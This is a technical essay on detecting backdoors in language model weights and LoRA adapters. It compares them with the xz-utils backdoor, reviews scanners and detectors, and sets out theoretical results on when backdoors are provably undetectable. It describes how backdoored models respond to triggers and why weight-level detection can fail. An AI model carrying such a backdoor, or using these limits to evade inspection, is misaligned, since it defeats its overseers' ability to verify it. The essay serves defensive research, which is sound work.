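Tanveer includes a table comparing the xz-utils backdoor with one in a model's weights. These are the rows about detection, in slightly simpler words:

| | xz-utils | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to look for it | Code review, comparing compiled files, reproducible builds | Comparing weights, testing behaviour |
| Sign in its behaviour | Unusually slow SSH logins | Very little change in predictions on eight prompts |
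| Ways to check where it came from | Reproducible builds, lists of software components | Trusted hashes, signatures, records of the model's history |

Tanveer calls the table "illustrative, not a matched comparison of attack effort or impact", and the same caution applies to detection. The row about behaviour compares slow logins, a side effect of running the xz-utils backdoor, with a figure for the altered model's ordinary output. The closest equivalent to that figure in xz would be whether the program still compressed files correctly, which would have revealed nothing either. The table gives no figure for the altered model's speed.

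The row also relies on only eight prompts. The altered Phi-2 was hard to distinguish from the original on those prompts, but a longer test might have found a difference.

The table also overstates how well the software methods detect backdoors. A reproducible build from the altered archive would not have revealed the xz-utils backdoor, and neither would a comparison of files compiled outside a Debian or RPM package build.

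### A scanner that cleared no models

Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence, so it can also examine a model that has no trusted copy:

1. If there is a trusted copy, it compares the weights.
2. It tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers.
3. It looks for unusual activations.
4. It puts the candidate triggers into typical chat messages and checks whether the model responds with risky requests, such as running a program or downloading a file. The scanner reads these requests without carrying them out.
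5. It labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

Unusual weights alone aren't enough for the strongest label, which is reasonable because the harmless Llama fine-tune also looked unusual. The fourth step decides whether a model gets that label. In one altered model, for example, the scanner found a token that made the model ask to open Notepad. An investigator can check a result like this by entering the token again.

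Tanveer reports these results for 22 models:

| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner examined most of these models without a trusted copy, so the results provide little evidence about weight comparison. Tanveer had also used some of the same models to refine the scanner's rules, so the scanner may well do worse on new ones. An earlier version had raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on a common way of encoding data.

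Suppose a company uses the scanner to decide which downloaded models its staff may run. If it blocks only the models labelled "backdoored", it will admit all 17 clean models and one backdoored one. If it admits only those labelled "clean", it will block every model, including the 17 clean ones, which the scanner labelled "suspicious".

The "backdoored" label is more useful because it comes with a token and a response that someone can check. No clean model received it, but 17 clean models are too few to rule out occasional false alarms. On this evidence, the label is a good reason for the company to reject a model, but its absence is not a reason to accept one.

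### Adapters

With an adapter, the investigator doesn't have to subtract anything, because the added weights come in a separate file.

A LoRA adapter stores each block of changes as two small matrices, B and A, whose product is the full change. In the toy layer with weights 0.5, −1, 2 and 0.25, suppose B contains 1 and 2, and A contains 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying each number in B by each in A gives changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, so the new weights are 0.6, −0.7, 2.2 and 0.85. This saves no space in such a small layer, but for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

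All of the adapter's weights are new, so the investigator still has to distinguish a backdoor from the effects of ordinary training. If someone merges the adapter into the model before sharing it, the investigator also needs the original model for comparison.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters from labelled examples, much as TrojAI's teams did with whole models. The researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters for this purpose. PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's two small matrices together so that adapters of different sizes have the same shape. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, this produces more than a billion numbers per adapter.

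On that model, PEFTGuard classified between 98.3% and 100% of adapters correctly, depending on the task and the type of trigger. Its average accuracy was at least 98% for each of five types of adapter and seven base models. In a test on film reviews, it scored about 99%, compared with 76% for Purdue's PICCOLO and 88% for MNTD, another detector trained on labelled models. On adapters that made a model give toxic answers, PEFTGuard scored 100% and MNTD scored 51%.

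Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues detected backdoored adapters using only 20 numbers per adapter, five for each of the four blocks of attention weights in one layer. These include the size of the change to the block and how much of that change lies in a single direction. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three model families with two to three billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each. Every detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in its test set.

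These are excellent results, but the tests were fairly easy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers in training and testing, and they assume that whoever planted the backdoor hasn't adapted to the detector. Their test sets were also small.

The studies also differ on what distinguishes a backdoored adapter. Lelle's statistic was based on the size of the adapters' weights and worked well only on the smaller of two models. In the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the overall size of the change was the weakest of five measurements, with an average AUC of about 0.6 on its own. The most useful measurement was different in each model family, so a buyer with an adapter for an unfamiliar model would need a new reference set to know which one to rely on.

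## Which detection signals carry over from code to weights

Detectors for backdoored models have mostly used signals specific to models, such as weight statistics and leaked training text. Different signals exposed software backdoors, and only some of those have counterparts in models.

| Signal | Software example | Counterpart in a model | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | xz-utils: slow start of the login server | None in a standard dense network | Arithmetic rules it out, with a few untested exceptions |
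| Crashes and memory errors | xz-utils: valgrind errors | Numerical overflow, or responses to the wrong inputs | Overflow is conjecture; tests have found responses to partial triggers |
| Mismatched copies | Linux: different checksums | Different hashes, weights or architecture | Good, if there is a trusted copy |
| Unusual stored content | xz-utils: test files that no test used | Outlying weights, inactive neurons, memorised text | Mixed |
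| Odd behaviour | event-stream: an unexpected warning | Unusual outputs or internal activity | Good, but mostly for inputs close to the trigger |

### Running time

The xz-utils backdoor slowed the login server because it ran extra instructions at every start to find the functions it would attach itself to. A backdoor in a model's weights only changes numbers that the network would multiply and add anyway, so it doesn't cause a similar slowdown.

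*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the usual estimate of this work, which is about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so one with seven billion parameters needs about

7,000,000,000 × 2 = 14,000,000,000 operations per token.

The calculation uses the number of weights, not their values, so changing a weight from 0.25 to 50 leaves the total at 14 billion. Attention also involves some operations that use no weights, and their number depends on the length of the text.

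A backdoored network still has to check every input for the trigger. In the toy layer with the hidden third input, the multiplication by 50 is that check. A clean layer of the same shape does a multiplication in the same place, so the check adds no computation. In software, checking for a trigger usually adds extra work. For example, event-stream's hidden code tried to decrypt its data wherever it ran, which caused the warning that exposed it.

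Real hardware complicates the argument slightly, because a chip's power use depends on the values of the numbers it processes. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that power use on one graphics processor varied by up to 67% when it multiplied matrices of the same size with different contents. A chip slows down when it reaches its power limit, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, notes that the values can also affect speed.

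Measuring a model's power use is unlikely to help an investigator much. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 differed from the original in only a few thousand weights, which would presumably have a tiny effect on power use. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more weights and could have a larger effect.

### When a backdoor could change the speed

The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes backdoors built into a network as extra branches, which normally have no visible effect until the trigger appears. A branch adds some computation, though a small one might add too little to notice. Such a branch would be easier to find by comparing the network's definition with the published design than by timing the network.

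An adapter also adds operations if the user keeps it separate from the model. The typical adapter described earlier would add about 0.8% to the arithmetic for its matrix, whether it was harmless or backdoored.

Another exception is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate blocks of weights called experts. A small part of the network called the router selects a few experts to process each token. Usually every token goes to the same number of experts, so the total arithmetic doesn't change, but chips handle the work less efficiently when most tokens go to the same few experts.

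*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* tested 100 ways of dividing the same amount of work among 16 experts. The median speed was about 96% of the reference speed when the work was spread most evenly and 89% when it was most concentrated, so the same calculation takes about 8% longer in the most concentrated case.

A trigger that sent most tokens to a few experts might therefore slow a model down. This is conjecture, because the experiment involved no backdoors and timed only one step of the calculation. Ordinary inputs also change the routing, and some ways of dividing the work among experts ran at different speeds even though they were about equally concentrated. An investigator would have to distinguish the backdoor's delay from this normal variation.

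A backdoor can make a model use more computation by making it write a longer answer. If the normal answer has 100 tokens and the triggered one has 300, a seven-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 trillion operations for the normal answer and 4.2 trillion for the triggered one. But anyone who received the longer answer could read it without having to measure the computation.

Changes in routing or output length would normally appear only when someone used the trigger. The delay Freund noticed was much easier to encounter because every login attempt caused it.

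### Crashes and memory errors

The valgrind errors occurred because the xz-utils backdoor mistakenly relied on a memory layout that some systems didn't have. Weights can't contain this kind of mistake because they aren't instructions. The program that runs the network decides where to read and write in memory, and it makes the same decisions for a clean model of the same design. Python files or a pickle file supplied with the model can cause memory errors, but people can investigate those with ordinary software tools.

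The closest equivalent in the weights themselves is numerical overflow. Computers store the numbers passing between layers in formats with a maximum value, which is 65,504 in one common 16-bit format. If a backdoor's weights produced a larger number, the model's output could become meaningless. Nobody appears to have found a backdoor this way. Clean models can overflow too, and a backdoor doesn't need such large numbers, as in the toy layer, where the output only jumps to 52.5.

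Backdoors in models have another kind of defect. They can respond to inputs the attacker didn't choose, such as the partial triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested. As with the valgrind errors, this can expose a backdoor by accident. But the xz-utils errors appeared in routine tests of unrelated software, whereas a user of the model would have to enter part of the trigger by chance.

### Mismatched copies

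Comparing a file with a trusted copy carries over better than any other method. A hash exposes an altered weight file at least as reliably as a checksum exposed the altered Linux file, and subtracting one set of weights from the other then shows which ones changed. The main limitations are that many models have no trusted copy and that harmless fine-tuning also changes the weights.

The same approach works for architecture. Developers often convert a finished model to another format, for example to run it on a phone. A tampered conversion tool could add a branch to the network without changing the original network definition. Childress and colleagues write that developers rarely compare the converted model with the one they checked.

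The gap between a model's original design and its exported version is very similar to the gap between the xz-utils repository and its release archive, and the remedy is similar too. Childress and colleagues recommend keeping an accurate specification of the original design and automatically comparing exported models with it. This comparison can reveal extra layers or an unexpected route from input to output, but it may miss additions that are closely integrated with the normal network.

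Reviewers without such a comparison may miss even a clear addition. In a user study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a part that researchers had added to a network.

### Unusual stored content

Jia Tan's test files were suspicious because no test used them. A programmer could check this by searching the tests for the files' names. The nearest equivalent in a model is a neuron that stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

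Fine-pruning uses this idea. It runs the model on clean inputs and removes the neurons that respond least, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Childress and colleagues call it effective against backdoors in the weights, but they also cite later work in which many such defences suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Inactivity is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean network may have neurons that respond only to rare subjects.

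Other kinds of unusual content have given mixed results. Searching the final layer for outlying rows identified many backdoored image classifiers but no backdoored language models for code, and only some backdoored models leak their triggers in memorised text. File size was a clue in Malka's comparison of the xz libraries, but a model with seven billion two-byte weights takes up 14 gigabytes with or without a backdoor.

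An unused branch in the architecture is easier to point to than an unusual weight, but someone still has to explain why it is there. Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Some of the warnings were about possible backdoors in the architecture.

Childress and colleagues describe Protect AI's findings as the "first confirmed examples" of branches added during conversion, but elsewhere they write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspicious branches. The second, more cautious description fits the evidence better, because without a demonstration, a strange branch could be left over from a conversion or be a harmless design choice.

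### Odd behaviour

Researchers have tested behavioural signals in models extensively, and many of them work. But they tend to appear only when the input contains the trigger or something close to it, as with the changes in attention that Microsoft's scanner measures. By contrast, the event-stream warning appeared on computers that had nothing to do with the bitcoin wallet the attack targeted, and strangers without the attacker's key set off the xz-utils delay.

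Without the trigger, a backdoored model's predictions can be extremely close to the original's. Tanveer measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models give every possible next token the same probability and increases as their predictions differ more. The average divergence between the altered Phi-2 and the original was 0.000015. Tanveer also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 in the same way except for the random choices made in training, and their average divergence was 0.0566, almost 3,800 times larger.

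The comparison uses two different models and only eight prompts, so the ratio doesn't apply to backdoored models in general. But it shows that harmless variation in training can change a model's ordinary behaviour far more than a backdoor does. An investigator without the exact original model would have trouble telling the backdoor's small effect from normal variation.

Software testers use fuzzing to search for odd behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs, and researchers have used a guided version to look for backdoors in ordinary software. A fuzzer for models could check for sudden changes in the answer or the model's confidence. Childress and colleagues report growing interest in this approach, but note that exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical.

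The search is easier if the investigator can guess what kind of trigger to look for. DeBackdoor, another tool in the survey, searches through possible image triggers such as shapes and patches. It needs only the model's outputs and a set of clean pictures less than 1% as large as the training data. Its developers reported nearly perfect detection across several network designs and attacks, but this depends on the trigger being a kind the tool searches for.

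### Tracing a signal to its cause

An investigator who finds a signal still has to trace it to its cause. Freund traced high processor use to a library, and then to code that intercepted a call made when a user logged in with a key. He could do this because each machine instruction has a defined effect, and a recording of a program's execution shows which instructions ran and in what order.

A weight has no such meaning by itself. In the toy example, the next layer multiplies the second output by 4. When the hidden third input is 1, the weight of 50 raises that output from 2.5 to 52.5, and the final result increases from 10 to 210. If the next layer multiplied the second output by 0, the weight of 50 would not affect the final result. Someone who looked only at the first layer would get the same suspicious statistic in both cases.

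Real networks have many more layers and weights, so a detector usually summarises them in a score. An extreme score, like that of one row in Tanveer's altered Phi-2, is a very good reason to examine the weights it summarises, but an investigator can't tell from the score what the change does.

Scores are also harder to apply to new cases than a debugger, which an engineer can use on both a compression library and a login server. Reese and colleagues report that detection methods that worked for one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed for another, such as language processing. TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt them, even when the general approach stayed the same.

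### What would confirm a backdoor

Freund confirmed the backdoor before anyone knew its trigger, because he could read the build script and trace the code. An investigator who can't read a model's weights this way usually needs to demonstrate the backdoor. The most convincing demonstration would be a recovered trigger that repeatedly changes the model's behaviour on new inputs.

Suppose an investigator suspects that a phrase makes a fine-tuned model give dangerous instructions. They add the phrase to 200 new questions, and the model gives dangerous instructions 190 times. On the same questions, the fine-tuned model does this twice with other meaningless phrases of the same length, and the base model does it twice with the original phrase. These invented results would be strong evidence that the fine-tuned model had learned a specific response to the phrase.

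The comparisons rule out some innocent explanations. If many unrelated phrases had the same effect, the model might simply be easy to confuse. If the base model responded the same way, the problem would predate the fine-tuning.

A trigger that works every time doesn't prove that somebody planted it, because clean models can have natural trojans. The model's response can provide further evidence. A patch that makes one traffic sign look like another could exploit a natural weakness, but it's much harder to think of an innocent reason for a meaningless token to make a model generate a request to open Notepad, as one did in Tanveer's tests. Records of the training data could show whether someone planted the trigger, as the disguised build script did for xz-utils.

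Confirming that a model is clean is even harder. Tanveer's scanner classified none of its 17 clean models as clean. Formal verification tools can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular input activates a hidden branch, and they return any activating change they find. But the proof covers only inputs very close to the chosen one, and Childress and colleagues warn that verifying modern networks takes a great deal of computation.

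### Could weights become more readable?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. If they succeed, an investigator might one day be able to determine what a suspicious group of weights does, much as Freund did with the code in liblzma. Compiled programs are also hard to read, and FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor only after decompiling Orion.

Researchers have made some progress. Antoun and colleagues found trigger features in Gaperon, and Petrowitsch and colleagues translated weight changes into words. But both teams relied on knowing something about the backdoor in advance.

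Decompiler developers can also rely on chip makers' published descriptions of each instruction and on the human-written rules that compilers follow. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent for weights, because training adjusts weights to improve the network's outputs and doesn't require the result to be understandable. Weights may well become easier to read, but the history of decompilers is not strong evidence that they will become as readable as code.

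### Does a signal have to exist?

Better tools could find more signals, but some backdoors may leave none that a tool could detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors in some simple kinds of model, even with full access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that backdoors can also be undetectable in deep networks that meet certain conditions, even to investigators with unlimited computing power.

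These results show that a backdoor can leave no detectable signal in the weights, but not that most do. TrojAI's detectors often found signals in models backdoored by more ordinary methods.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore asked an easier question. Their defender receives a particular input along with the model and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. The problem takes the form of a game:

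1. The attacker chooses the type of inputs and an original function f, which answers yes or no to each input.
2. Chance selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of one half, and must say which.

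The defender can examine the whole function and run it on other random inputs. The trigger has to be random because otherwise the attacker could choose an original function that already had one exception, then move that exception to insert the backdoor. The defender would see a function with one exception whether or not it was backdoored, and could only guess.

This game is closer to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting a downloaded one. A defender who can always win it could recognise a trigger when someone enters it, but might still not be able to tell from the weights alone whether the model has a backdoor.

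### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the functions are, which is usually measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label any single number yes or no, but none can label 3 yes and 5 no.

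If the VC dimension is d and the backdoor changes a fraction ε of the answers, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is roughly 1 minus a constant times dε, and never less than one half. The defender can therefore win reliably if the backdoor changes far fewer than 1 in d answers.

The defender can win by learning a replacement function and comparing its answer on the suspicious input with the suspect function's answer. Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one answer in a million. The defender runs the suspect function on 200,000 random inputs and learns a new function from the answers. The sample probably contains none of the changed answers, so the new function usually answers as the original would have. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. With enough repetitions, the defender provably reaches the right verdict at least 98.5%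 of the time.

If the backdoor could change one answer in 1,000, the same calculation would guarantee nothing better than guessing. Large neural networks are very flexible, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that change an extremely small share of their answers. The learning method in the proof is also far too slow to be practical.

Christiano and colleagues then limited the defender to efficient methods. They proved that the defender can still win if the functions are efficiently learnable. But if the functions can be any logical circuits of reasonable size, then under cryptographic assumptions no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Such circuits are complex enough for an attacker to hide the difference between f and f*.

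### A signal that comes from reading the mechanism

One defence for decision trees requires no learning. In a decision tree, an input passes through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. The defender counts the questions a suspicious input passed through and rejects the input if there were too many.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and normal inputs are random bit strings. An input reaches a particular leaf 20 questions deep about once in a million times, so its chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep is less than 0.1%. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to use a rarely reached leaf, so reaching a deep leaf is a good sign of the trigger.

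Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function reaches its answer. It does on a small scale what interpretability researchers hope to do with networks, and it takes no longer than running the tree once.

The same idea can fail even when every part of a function is readable. Suppose a formula with 20 inputs returns true if the last two are both 1. A backdoored version also returns true if the first 19 are all 1, so the two disagree on only one input. If the backdoored formula is written plainly, the extra condition stands out because it holds for only 1 in 524,288 random inputs. But there is an equivalent formula in which every step receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no step looks unusual. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form.

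They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic concealment in their circuit result, but find it much more plausible that trained networks are obscure in a looser sense. They also point out that detection could be easier for a defender who knew how the function was made. In their circuit example, someone with the secret key used to build the function could easily recognise the trigger.

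### Backdoors that come only from poisoned labels

Attackers who work through training data have less freedom than the theorems about undetectable backdoors allow. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model must learn the rule from those examples during training, so a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it by poisoning either.

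Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule increased together when the rule was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard to learn.

This is encouraging for defenders, but reconstructing a backdoor's rule is different from discovering that a model has a backdoor. Kaneko's defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor. Someone might obtain these after an attack, but an investigator who has just downloaded a suspicious model doesn't have them.
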